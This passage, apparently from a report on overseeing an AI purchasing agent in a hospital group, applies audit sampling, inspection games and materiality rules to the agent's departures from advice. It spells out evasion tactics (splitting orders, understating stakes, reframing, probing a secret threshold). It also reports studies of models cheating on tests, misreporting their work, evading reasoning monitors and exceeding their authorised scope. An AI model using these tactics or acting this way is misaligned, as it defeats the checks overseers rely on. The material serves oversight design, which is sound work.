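| Readings of €5,900 departures | 71 | 843 |
| Average saving per reading | €5.00 | €26.60 |

With these figures, the value-weighted readings pay for themselves, since each costs €25. They are worse for estimating how many departures are mistakes, because the sample contains too many large departures. The group can correct for this by giving each small departure in the sample more weight, but the estimate will be less precise if most of the mistakes are among the small departures.

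Value-weighted sampling also makes it harder for an agent to avoid review by splitting a departure into smaller ones. Suppose the agent splits a departure with €90,000 at stake into ten parts of €9,000. Each part is below the €10,000 cut-off, and the total is below the €100,000 limit on the running account for its purpose. If every departure has an equal chance of selection, the sample misses all ten parts about 70% of the time. With value-weighting, each part has a 9/14 chance of selection, so the chance of missing all ten is (5/14)^10, or about 0.003%. The table shows what happens if the agent splits the departure further.

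| Parts | All missed with equal chances | All missed with value-weighting | Parts read on average with value-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of €9,000 | 70% | 0.003% | 6.4 |
| 30 of €3,000 | 34% | 0.07% | 6.4 |
| 90 of €1,000 | 4% | 0.13% | 6.4 |

The readers always see 6.4 parts on average (€90,000 / €14,000), because smaller parts are less likely to be selected but there are more of them. Even with infinitely many parts, the chance of missing them all would be only *e*^−6.4, or about 0.16%. The protection is weaker for smaller totals. If the agent splits €20,000 into ten parts, the readers see 1.4 of them on average, and none about 21% of the time.

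These figures assume that the system draws each departure independently. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a guide for accountants, also describes systematic selection, where the auditor picks items at a regular interval. An agent that worked out the interval and the starting point could place its bad departures in the gaps. To avoid a predictable pattern, the US Code of Federal Regulations requires food-container inspectors who skip some batches to choose which ones at random. It forbids, for example, skipping "every other lot".

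A fixed monthly quota creates a similar gap. If the group stopped after 2,000 readings and reached that number on the 25th, any departures the agent made during the rest of the month would go unreviewed. If each departure were instead drawn separately, with the same chance of being read, that chance would not fall late in the month. The monthly total would vary, usually by less than 90 either way.

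### Understated values and unrecognised parts

Monetary-unit sampling relies on accurate recorded values. Ciferi's *What is monetary unit sampling?*, a software vendor's glossary, warns that understated or missing items get little or no coverage. This matters less to an auditor who suspects a company of exaggerating its assets, since exaggerated items are more likely to be sampled. It matters more to the hospital group, because an agent that wants to avoid readers will understate the stakes. If the agent records €90 for each of the ten €9,000 parts, the chance that at least one of them reaches a reader drops from almost 100% to about 6%.

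Weighting by the price of the order would be harder to manipulate, but the decision not to buy saline has no price, so it would never be selected. The group could weight by its own estimate of the stakes for each type of product, and choose some of the readings by equal-chance draws. If it chooses 500 of the 2,000 readings this way, every departure has a 0.9% chance of selection, whatever value the agent recorded. The other 1,500 readings, weighted by value, have only about a 0.1% chance of missing all ten honestly valued parts.

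A reader may also examine one part without recognising the whole, because an order with €9,000 at stake may look reasonable on its own. ACCA lists this kind of failure, in which an auditor looks at the right item but misses what is wrong with it, among the risks of an audit. If each reader of a part has only a 10% chance of seeing a problem, the chance that anyone sees one falls to about half, even though six or seven parts have been read. The ordering system should therefore show the reader other recent departures for the same purpose next to the one it has drawn.

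### When cheating does not pay

So far, this section has assumed that sampling does not change the agent's behaviour. Game theorists have studied what happens when it does, beginning with arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, and includes auditing and environmental surveillance among its uses. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the basic situation, in which an inspectee may gain by breaking a rule but is punished if the inspector detects the violation. The inspector would rather deter the violation than detect it.

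Suppose a bad departure gains the agent *G* if nobody notices, and costs it a penalty *P*, without the gain, if someone does. Let *a* be the chance that the departure reaches a reader and *q* the chance that the reader notices. Cheating doesn't pay when

*a* × *q* × *P* > (1 − *a* × *q*) × *G*, or equivalently *a* × *q* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

With equal-chance sampling, *a* × *q* is 1/28 × 1/2 = 1/56, so the penalty must be more than 55 times the gain. With value-weighted sampling, *a* × *q* is about 32% for a part with €9,000 at stake, so a penalty of just over twice the gain is enough.

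Value-weighting also lets the group use the same penalty for departures of any size. Suppose the agent gains 10% of the stakes from each bad departure and keeps the gain even if a reader notices. The chance that a reader notices is the stakes divided by €28,000, so a flat penalty above €2,800 outweighs the gain on average, whether €50 or €9,000 is at stake. If every departure were equally likely to be noticed, one with €9,000 at stake would need a penalty of over €50,000.

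An AI agent has no money of its own, so its gains and penalties would have to be scores in its training or something else that it has learned to pursue. It is uncertain whether a stated penalty would deter it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open models play a trading system that had used inside information and then had to report on the trade. An instruction to maximize returns made the models favour concealment more when concealment would protect the profit and, to a lesser extent, even when it would forfeit the profit. For Gemma 4 26B, the increase was 12 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second. Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory, and his checks suggest that the models didn't represent the payoffs reliably. The evidence is therefore weak, but it is still a reason to measure whether a penalty works before relying on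 it.

### Keeping the promise to read

Reviews that deter cheating can look like a waste of money, because reviewers find nothing when the agent behaves well. A manager who wants to save money will then cut the reviews, and once the agent learns of this, it again has an incentive to cheat. For this reason, neither side can settle on a fixed choice in the simplest inspection games, so each acts partly at random.

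The result can be poor for the hospital group. A manager who orders a reading only when it pays for itself has no reason to read about departures with €500 at stake until 25 / (0.5 × 500) = 10% of them are bad.

The group does better if it commits to reading regardless. Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits* why this is difficult. By the time an audit is due, the principal may no longer want to pay for it, and outsiders can hardly check whether the principal is auditing at random or making any effort. The group could fix the budget for a year, let software make the draws, and publish the number of readings. It could also report how many of the planted mistakes its readers noticed, which would show whether they were reading carefully.

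### Why a random audit can beat a fixed rule

A fixed rule also wastes audits. Suppose a taxpayer saves €1,000 by lying and, if an audit reveals the lie, loses this gain and pays a €4,000 penalty. By the condition above, an audit chance just over 20% keeps the taxpayer honest. A rule that audits everyone in the same position requires nearly five times as many audits and deters no more lies. Under such a rule, everyone outside the group also knows they won't be audited.

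*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) shows that in very general circumstances it is best to audit some reports at random and reward people whose audited reports prove truthful. The reward makes honesty more attractive without a harsher penalty. The hospital group could offer a similar reward by counting each sampled departure that passes its checks towards a higher cut-off for that type of product.

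Their work concerns many taxpayers who each report once, and an auditor who can always discover the truth. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a problem closer to the hospital group's shortage of readers. Their principal divides a resource among several people who all want as much as possible, and can audit only some of them. The best policy combines random audits within a group defined by a cut-off in the claims with allocations that differ from the ideal to keep people honest. This supports combining a cut-off with a lottery, but their audits also reveal the truth every time, while the hospital group's readers miss half of the mistakes.

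### Tightening and relaxing the checks

A customer who receives a batch of goods from a factory examines a random sample and refuses the batch if too many items are defective. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the international standard for this, adds switching rules that make inspection stricter when quality falls and allow lighter inspection when quality stays good. The standard's stated purpose is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer.

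SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the triggers:

| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The customer refuses 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches | Tightened |
| Tightened | The customer accepts 5 batches in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | The customer refuses 5 batches | Stop inspection |
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | The customer refuses 1 batch | Normal |

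According to Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, the documentation for a testing program, a batch that passes one of the simplest sampling plans adds 2 points to the producer's score, and a refused batch resets it to zero. After a single refusal, the producer needs 15 accepted batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, as well as steady production and the approval of the responsible authority.

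For the purchasing agent, a batch could be one week's departures for one product type. Suppose there are 20 types, and the readers examine 25 departures of each type a week, which uses up the 2,000 readings in four weeks. They reject the week if they notice two or more serious mistakes. If 2% of the departures are mistakes, the chance of rejecting a week is about 3%, and the chance of switching to tightened inspection within five weeks is under 1%. If 10% are mistakes, these chances rise to about 36% and 59%. The rule therefore rarely tightens inspection of a product type with few mistakes, but it often takes more than five weeks to tighten inspection of one with many.

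A factory loses sales when a customer refuses its goods, whereas the agent would lose discretion. Under tightened inspection, the group could lower the cut-off for that type of product from €10,000 to €2,500. If the readers rejected five weeks under tightened inspection, the agent would have to follow the advice or ask for approval. Unlike a fine, this limits the damage even if the agent doesn't care about losing discretion.

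Weeks with very few departures should not count towards an agent's return from tightened to normal inspection. Otherwise, an agent could follow every recommendation for five weeks, good or bad, and return to normal inspection without making a single sound departure. *MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, also requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects before inspection can return to normal. The group can replay the agent's decisions that went wrong to test whether the cause has been corrected.

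ISO's standard applies separately to each production process a producer uses. A new version of the agent's model is in effect a new process, so its score should start at zero, even if the old version had passed for a year. The 2026 edition also lets a customer skip inspecting whole batches from a qualified producer. The hospital group should be cautious about copying this, because an update can change every decision at once, while a factory's machines usually wear out gradually.

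### If nobody can punish the agent

An agent that nobody can overrule loses neither money nor discretion when a reader finds a bad departure, so *P* is zero and the condition for deterrence can't hold. People can still use the sample to estimate how often the agent departs from advice without a good reason, as long as the agent can't choose what they see.

They could arrange this in three steps. First, the agent publishes a digital fingerprint of each log entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the entry. Next, a public lottery that the agent doesn't control selects some of the entries. The agent then hands those over, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. If the agent refused to hand over an entry, outsiders would see the refusal and could count that entry as a bad one in their estimate.

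Reviewing a sample doesn't show whether the agent logged everything. To check that, people would have to compare the log with what they can observe for themselves, such as the lorries that arrive at a hospital. The review also gives them no power over the agent. But an agent that means well can still be wrong, and if reviewers find its mistakes, it has a reason to change its decisions even without a threat.

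### Recording the reason before the draw

The agent should log a short reason for every departure when it decides, before the system draws the sample. This adds very little work, since the readers see only the reasons for the sampled departures. If the agent wrote a reason only after a departure was selected, it would know that someone was about to examine it, and might also know how the purchase had turned out. It could then give the reason that looked best in hindsight.

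The agent may also have had no reason at the time that it could later report. Shkolnikov asked the two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had reached the same state at that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others didn't. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the models' answers were spread over all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the models gave that option about 99.9% probability.

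Likewise, when a model explained a choice it had already made, its explanation fit whichever option had come up. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models recovered that reason. A purchasing agent that has to explain a glove order three weeks later may also read the order and invent a reason that fits it, without intending to deceive.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When the first reply gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse, but six stayed almost perfect, so the benefit of a recorded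 reason depends on the model. Human participants in a similar test overlooked 91% of the swaps, which suggests that written reasons would help human buyers too.

More recent models also readily explain their answers afterwards. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged writers' ages, learned the right answer and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 began by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

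### Whether the recorded reason was the real one

An early record stops the agent from changing its reason later, but the recorded reason can still be wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on a distinction between explanations that readers find plausible and those that are faithful to the process behind the decision. People can't reliably tell the two apart in their own explanations either.

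Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the first work of this kind showed that hints systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Young then examined the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

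| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. Models that followed a professor's opinion usually admitted it in the answer, but when the hint was information they weren't supposed to have, 62.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning. The share of reasoning-only cases ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% between models. Young searched for keywords, so he may have missed hints that a model paraphrased. A model that mentions a hint also hasn't necessarily explained how it used it.

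The hospital group should therefore show the reader the agent's reasoning alongside the recorded reason. If the recorded reason is "better price" but the reasoning mentions a supplier's promise of future discounts, the reader knows to ask about that promise. This helps only while the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and is better able to control that reasoning. But OpenAI also found the model less likely to break safety restrictions overall, and based its concern about the reasoning largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

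Anthropic, however, describes the reasoning of its model Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. Anthropic is assessing its own product here, and reasoning that matches the model's behaviour may still omit some influences on the decision.

An agent's reasons may be least reliable for the decisions that most need them. *TriEx* (2026) compared AI agents' explanations in a card game with their actions and the state of the game. Most explanations were faithful in the opening round, when the players had little information. The agents rationalized much more in later rounds, when there were shared cards and a longer history of bets. If the same is true of purchasing, the group can trust the reason for a glove order more than the reason for a scanner contract.

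Training for faithfulness improved a model's stated reasons only somewhat in the one case measured here. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the stated reason matched the reference reason in 38% of cases before training and 47% after. Even a match doesn't show that the reason produced the decision, according to the paper.

The group can test this for the departures in its sample. Suppose the agent wrote that it avoided the recommended supplier because delivery would take nine days. The group first checks whether that was true. It then gives a copy of the agent the same decision ten times, with the delivery time changed to one day. If the copy still avoids the supplier in nine of the ten runs, the delivery time was probably not the main reason. The agent may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own, so the group should look for a second one before concluding that the stated reason was false.

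### Software that reads every reason

People have to sample because they read slowly, but software can read everything. OpenAI says it uses a significant amount of computing to monitor all of Astra's tool use for its external customers. The hospital group could have a program read all 56,000 recorded reasons and pass the suspicious ones to its staff.

Suppose the program flags 80% of the unjustified departures and 2% of the sound ones. If there are 20 unjustified departures, it flags 16 of them along with about 1,120 sound ones. The readers can examine all of these and still have about 860 readings left. A random sample of 2,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20 unjustified departures.

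But the program's errors may not be independent. If an agent has learned to write reasons that the program accepts, the program could miss all 20, and the readers would see only false alarms. The group should therefore use the remaining readings for a random sample of the departures that the program did not flag. That sample has about a 28% chance of including at least one of the 20, compared with 52% if the group used all its readings for random checks.

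## Reframing a departure so that it does not count, and who classifies it

Running totals, random checks and software that reads every reason work only if the log records a departure as a departure, and at roughly the right value. Reframing means describing a departure, the advice or the alternatives so that the decision doesn't meet the threshold. It is easier than splitting because the purchasing agent doesn't have to change its order or place a second one.

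### Forms of reframing

An agent can understate the stakes. Suppose the purchasing agent buys the cheaper relay for a scanner, with €19,950 at stake, but records €6,000 because it assumes that another scanner could take most of the patients. The departure then falls below the hospital group's current cut-off of €10,000. It is still logged, so a reader may find it in a random check.

The agent can also call the departure an interpretation of the advice. If the purchasing office recommends a certain surgical drape "or an equivalent", the agent might buy a thinner one and record that it followed the recommendation. The agent may be right, because most advice leaves something open. The office is the best judge of what it meant, so the agent could send it a one-line note about each new interpretation. If the office disagrees, the orders count as departures.

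An agent can also change the baseline. If the office recommends 100 pallets of saline and the agent orders 130, the agent can compare its order with last year's 125 and record a difference of 4% instead of 30%. The ordering system can prevent this by storing the office's original advice and calculating the difference itself.

Some reframing happens before the agent receives any advice. Suppose the agent wants infusion pump B and expects the office to recommend pump A. It asks only whether pump B meets the hospitals' safety requirements, the office says yes, and the agent buys pump B "as advised". To prevent this, the group could set the question in advance for each type of purchase, such as which product to buy, from whom, how many and at what price.

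An agent with several advisers can consult them all and cite the one who agrees. If each adviser wrongly approves a bad order 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. An agent whose adviser is an AI model could do something similar by asking it five times in different words. The log should therefore contain every consultation, and the group should decide in advance whose advice counts for each product.

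The agent might also not ask for advice at all. If the group lets it skip advice in emergencies, it could label a routine order of gloves an emergency, and without a recommendation there would be no departure. The group can prevent this by treating missing advice as a departure and having the ordering system obtain the recommendation afterwards.

Finally, the agent can present a choice as inaction. For example, a cleaning contract worth €60,000 a year renews automatically on 1 July, and the office advises cancelling it. The agent records no decision and lets the contract renew. The recommendation needs a deadline, as it does when the agent decides not to buy saline.

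Many of these cases would end up among the 1,940,000 decisions a month logged as following the advice. Software can compare each order with the recommendation and flag any difference in product, supplier, quantity, price or date. Where the advice leaves room for interpretation, the group can have people read a small sample. If 1% of the decisions logged as following the advice were hidden departures, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. With only 194 hidden departures in the month (0.01%), the chance would be 3%.

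### Evasion and self-serving error

An agent may reframe a departure deliberately or because of an error that happens to suit it. The log entry looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

The group can first check whether the errors favour the agent. Suppose the group later learns the true stakes of 200 departures that the agent misjudged. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the agent would probably have understated the stakes in 86 to 114 of them. If it understated them in 140, its estimates are biased downward.

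An agent can underestimate how material its departures are without wishing to deceive. Training that penalised it whenever a departure drew questions would have favoured low estimates. The result can also be biased when each step is unbiased. If the agent rechecks an estimate only when the first result would require a justification, it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

The pattern of an agent's errors suggests their cause. If the agent understates all stakes by 30%, it has a general bias, and the ordering system can correct this by dividing every estimate by 0.7. If it understates only the stakes between €10,000 and €14,000, it is responding to the cut-off, and would probably respond to a correction by lowering its figures further. The group can confirm this with the same test as for splitting, a rerun with a different cut-off. If the estimate changes with the cut-off,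 the agent shouldn't make the estimate.

### How managers judge their own accounting errors

The best evidence on how people apply a materiality threshold to themselves comes from American company accounts. When managers find an error in published accounts, they must decide whether it is material. If it is, they must correct the old accounts and publicly warn investors not to rely on them. If it isn't, they can correct it much less conspicuously, or leave it. The auditor has to agree, but the managers judge first, and calling the error material is far more embarrassing for them than calling it immaterial.

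Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied how managers defend these judgements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sometimes asks a company to explain why it considered an error immaterial. The company has 10 days to reply and typically writes five to ten pages. The correspondence later becomes public. The researchers looked for such letters about errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015.

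| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors that companies disclosed and treated as immaterial | 2,748 |
| Cases in which the SEC asked for an explanation | 116 |
| Cases with a public explanation | 108 |
| Explanations that the SEC challenged | 17 |
| Cases in which the SEC openly disagreed | 7 |
| Cases in which it did not accept the company's conclusion | 3 |

A common rule of thumb treats errors below 5% of earnings as immaterial. Half of the explanations that gave a figure for earnings described an error of at least 23.7% in one period, and three-quarters described one of at least 7.9%. The managers had still judged all these errors immaterial.

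The managers rarely hid the size of an error. The researchers used a commercial database to calculate the effect of errors on 154 quarters and years, including some that the managers had left out of their explanations. The effects in the omitted periods were not significantly larger than in the others.

Instead, managers explained the large percentages away. In 31% of cases, they argued that earnings or another benchmark had been abnormally low. This can be a good argument. If a company that normally earns $10 million a quarter earns only $200,000 in one quarter, a $50,000 error is 25% of that quarter's earnings but only 0.5% of a normal quarter's. About half of the periods in which the error exceeded 5% did have unusually low earnings, or earnings close to zero.

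To test the claims, the researchers took 69 quarters and years that managers had called abnormally low and compared each with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 of them, the supposedly low figure was at or above the average. Three of these came from companies close to breaking even, which the SEC accepts as a mitigating circumstance. That left 12 suspect claims, or 17% of the total. When the researchers instead compared each period with those just before and after it, the number of suspect claims rose to 18, or 26%. The SEC challenged none of the 69 claims.

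The SEC was lenient in other ways too. Of the 17 explanations it challenged, it asked for a more thorough analysis in ten and disputed the conclusion in seven. It did not accept three of those seven conclusions, but only one of the three companies issued the public warning. Another declined, and the SEC took no further action. According to Acito and colleagues, the SEC may have been lax, agreed with the managers, or wanted to avoid many corrections for small errors.

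The study can't show how often managers misclassify errors in general. The SEC tends to ask about difficult cases, and managers may have improved their reasoning after it wrote to them. The sample also contains no errors that managers had classified as material.

The managers compared errors with benchmarks in an average of 6.4 ways per case, and some applied the 5% rule to assets or revenue as well as earnings. For the typical company in the sample, 5% of earnings was $3 million and 5% of assets was $84 million. The choice of benchmark is a greater problem with an AI agent, because it could try hundreds of comparisons and report the most favourable one. This is another reason to fix the base in advance.

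The group can also automate the test that the researchers used. If the agent claims that a ward's use of saline was abnormally low last month, the ordering system can compare that month's use with the previous three years. This takes almost no work, whereas the SEC's staff would have had to look up each company's earlier accounts.

### Why a number is not enough

SEC staff warned against relying solely on a percentage in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), ten years before the earliest of these cases. The bulletin describes a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor conclude that the overstatement is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accepts the 5% rule as a first step, but finds that exclusive reliance on it "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

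Like the German courts, the staff asks what a reasonable reader would consider important, and a small error can meet this test. The staff lists nine things to consider, including whether the error:

- turns a loss into a profit;
- hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- affects compliance with regulations or the terms of a loan;
- increases managers' pay;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

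The list also includes errors in an especially important part of the business and in items that the company could have measured precisely. For example, an error in an unpaid bill may matter more than an error of the same size in an estimate of what a lawsuit will cost. Any of these circumstances can make an error material, however small the amount, though none does so automatically.

The staff also rejects the idea that managers may deliberately misstate figures if the amounts are small. Managers who do this to improve reported profits presumably believe that investors care about the difference, so their intent is evidence that the misstatement is material. American law requires companies to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books, whether or not an error is material. Companies don't have to spend large sums correcting trivial errors, but they have little excuse for leaving a known error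 uncorrected when fixing it is cheap.

The same distinction suits an AI agent's log. The agent doesn't have to justify a departure with €9,000 at stake, but its log entry should still be accurate. If it calculates €9,000 and deliberately records €4,000, the departure needs no justification either way, because both amounts are below the cut-off. The false entry still deserves a reader's attention, because the agent may be falsifying others.

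The nine considerations cover how a small error can be material, but not whether a large one can be immaterial for similar reasons. Acito and colleagues found that managers argued it can, often successfully. In 41% of cases, managers admitted that at least one of the nine considerations applied and still considered the error immaterial. They most often left out whether the company could have measured the item precisely, a consideration that tends to count against them.

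Admitting one of the nine was also the only feature, error size included, that clearly made a challenge more likely. The evidence is weak because there were only 17 challenges, but it suggests a risk for the hospital group. If its readers mainly question what the agent admits and overlook what it omits, they will train it to admit less.

The group should therefore use special circumstances only to require additional justifications. Otherwise, an agent with €50,000 at stake could always find some circumstance that made its departure unimportant.

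### Departures that always need a justification

Several of the SEC's considerations have close counterparts in purchasing. But an AI agent can also affect its own powers and the rules that govern it, and the value of its orders may not reflect those effects. The hospital group could require a justification for four kinds of departure regardless of the stakes, and for any deliberately false log entry.

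The agent should justify any departure that widens its own powers. Suppose a wholesaler offers to accept the agent's orders without the group's confirmation code. The office advises against this, but the agent accepts because skipping the code saves three minutes per order. Nothing is at stake that day, but the group has lost a way to stop later orders, whose value nobody has estimated yet. The agent should also justify taking on more subagents or a higher spending limit.

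A departure that hides information also needs a justification. The office might recommend a supplier that reports every delivery electronically, while the agent chooses a cheaper one that sends a monthly invoice. Readers are then less likely to notice mistakes. If the agent makes 50 departures through this supplier a month with €20,000 at stake, and the chance that a reader notices a mistake falls from 50% to 25%, each reading saves €100 instead of €200. The group loses €5,000 a month, even if each delivery is fine.

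Departures that alter the threshold, or the data behind it, can do the most damage. If the agent splits surgical drapes into three products in the catalogue, the running account for drapes becomes three accounts, each with its own €100,000 limit. The split itself involves no spending, but it can exempt thousands of later orders from justification. Its effects are also harder to notice, because the agent no longer has to write the justifications that would have drawn attention to the change.

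The last kind is a departure that improves the measure by which people judge the agent. For example, postponing €40,000 of orders until 1 July makes the agent's June savings look better. The agent may have a good reason to do this, such as an expected price cut. But its training gives it a reason to overrate such a departure, much as a bonus gives a manager a reason to overrate an accounting choice that increases the bonus.

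The agent could reframe these departures too, for example by calling its new powers temporary. The rule should therefore refer to effects that someone else can check: whether the agent can now do anything it couldn't do before, whether readers can see less than before, and whether any of last month's departures would now be classified differently. Software can check the last of these by applying the changed rule to the old log.

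The group should normally block an agent from changing its own threshold and require approval before it gains new powers. The agent must at least justify such actions, but a justification doesn't give it authority it lacks.

### How AI models treat the letter of a rule

Recent tests suggest that an agent may satisfy the wording of a measure while defeating its purpose. When METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task doesn't allow. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often this happens.

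METR's result depended heavily on how it classified these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated length of task |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that classified its own attempts could have raised its result more than twentyfold without properly completing another task.

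Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

The problem has also affected OpenAI's later models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A purchasing agent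 that never gives up on an order may treat the duty to ask for advice as an obstacle to completing it.

The closest example to reframing comes from AISI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes concluded an action was outside its permitted scope but took it, reasoning, for example, that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The tests were simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model's awareness of this may have affected its behaviour.

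*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's own evaluations, which found that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. If the purchasing agent left out that a supplier's safety certificate had expired, a high-stakes departure could look routine.

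None of these tests asked a model to classify its own departures from advice. They were also designed to find bad behaviour, which may be much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence justifies checking an agent's classifications but doesn't show how often they will be wrong.

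### Who should classify

Four parties could decide whether a departure is above the threshold.

| Who classifies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows its reasons and can classify before it acts | May benefit from a low classification |
| The advisers | Know what the advice meant and why they gave it | May benefit from a high classification |
| A separate AI model | Can examine every departure immediately | May make the same errors as the agent |
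| Readers afterwards | Can check the agent's claims against the records | See few departures, some of them too late |

The group could let more than one of them classify departures, and treat a departure as material if any of them classifies it that way. Suppose 4,000 departures a month are above the cut-off and the agent recognises 80% of them, missing 800. If a separate model also recognises 80%, and its errors are independent of the agent's, the two together miss only 160. If the second model is a copy of the agent's, it may miss all 800 for the same reasons.

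The second opinion takes up reading time. If the separate model wrongly flags 2% of the 56,000 departures below the cut-off, it adds 1,120 needless justifications to the 3,840 that are due. That leaves 1,040 of the month's 6,000 readings for random checks, instead of 2,000.

The separate model should get the order, the advice and the stock records, as well as the agent's account of them. It can't rely on the agent's reasoning, since OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning (quoted by thezvi).

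An adviser with no limit on demanding justifications might demand one every time the agent rejected its advice. The group could limit the purchasing office to 100 challenges a month and give back each one that the readers consider worthwhile. The office would then have a reason to save its challenges for departures where it knows something the agent doesn't.

Readers may have the opposite problem of knowing too much. The decision to buy a cheap relay will look important if the relay failed and trivial if it worked. Readers should therefore classify a departure before they learn how it turned out. They are mainly useful for measuring how often the other three are wrong and in which direction.

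### Who may change the threshold, and who may know it

Everyone who applies the threshold may have a reason to move it. Moving it could mean fewer questions for the agent, more influence for the purchasing office or a smaller backlog for the readers. Someone who is accountable for both the losses and the time spent reading should therefore set the threshold. In the hospital group, the finance director could set the amounts and the chief pharmacist could set the list that protects patients.

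Before a change takes effect, the group should apply the new rule to last month's log and publish the result. If raising the cut-off to €12,000 would exempt 700 departures, people can look at them before they agree. The change should apply only to later decisions, so nobody can use it to excuse a departure that has already gone wrong.

An agent can learn a fixed threshold, even a secret one, by observing which departures it is asked to justify, and then aim just below it. If the agent knows that the threshold is below €20,000, eight departures of suitable size are enough to locate it to within about €80. An agent that departs from advice 2,000 times a day could do this in a morning.

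Keeping the threshold secret also has drawbacks. An agent can't apply a rule that it doesn't know, so someone else has to classify every departure. An honest agent can't send a justification in advance when a decision will be hard to undo. Outsiders can't tell whether the group quietly raised the threshold to avoid an embarrassing explanation.

The SEC does not rely on a secret threshold. The 5% rule of thumb is widely known, but Acito and colleagues found that the chance of the SEC asking for an explanation did not jump at 5%, so staying just below it gave companies no special protection. The SEC also publishes the letters once a case is closed, so other companies can see how it judges.

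The hospital group could similarly publish its cut-off, its list and the name of the person who can change them. It should keep secret only which departures it will check at random and which of the readers' cases contain planted mistakes.

### Rules and judgement

Everyone who applies a rule such as "over €10,000" gets the same answer, and anyone can check that answer later. But such a rule can't cover everything that matters. According to the SEC's staff, the board that sets American accounting standards rejected a general formula because it held that only people with all the facts can judge materiality properly, and that no general standard could cover everything an experienced person considers.

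However, managers could use their judgement to call an error of 23.7% immaterial. Many of them may have been right, but an outsider cannot tell without the company's full explanation. A purchasing agent that judged each of its 60,000 departures individually would produce the mass of explanations that the threshold was supposed to reduce.

Listing everything the agent must not do won't solve this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI investigated agents that had gone beyond the limits of a test and noted that nobody had explicitly told them what was prohibited. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but they aren't always enough. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes continued its simulated attacks after reading that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

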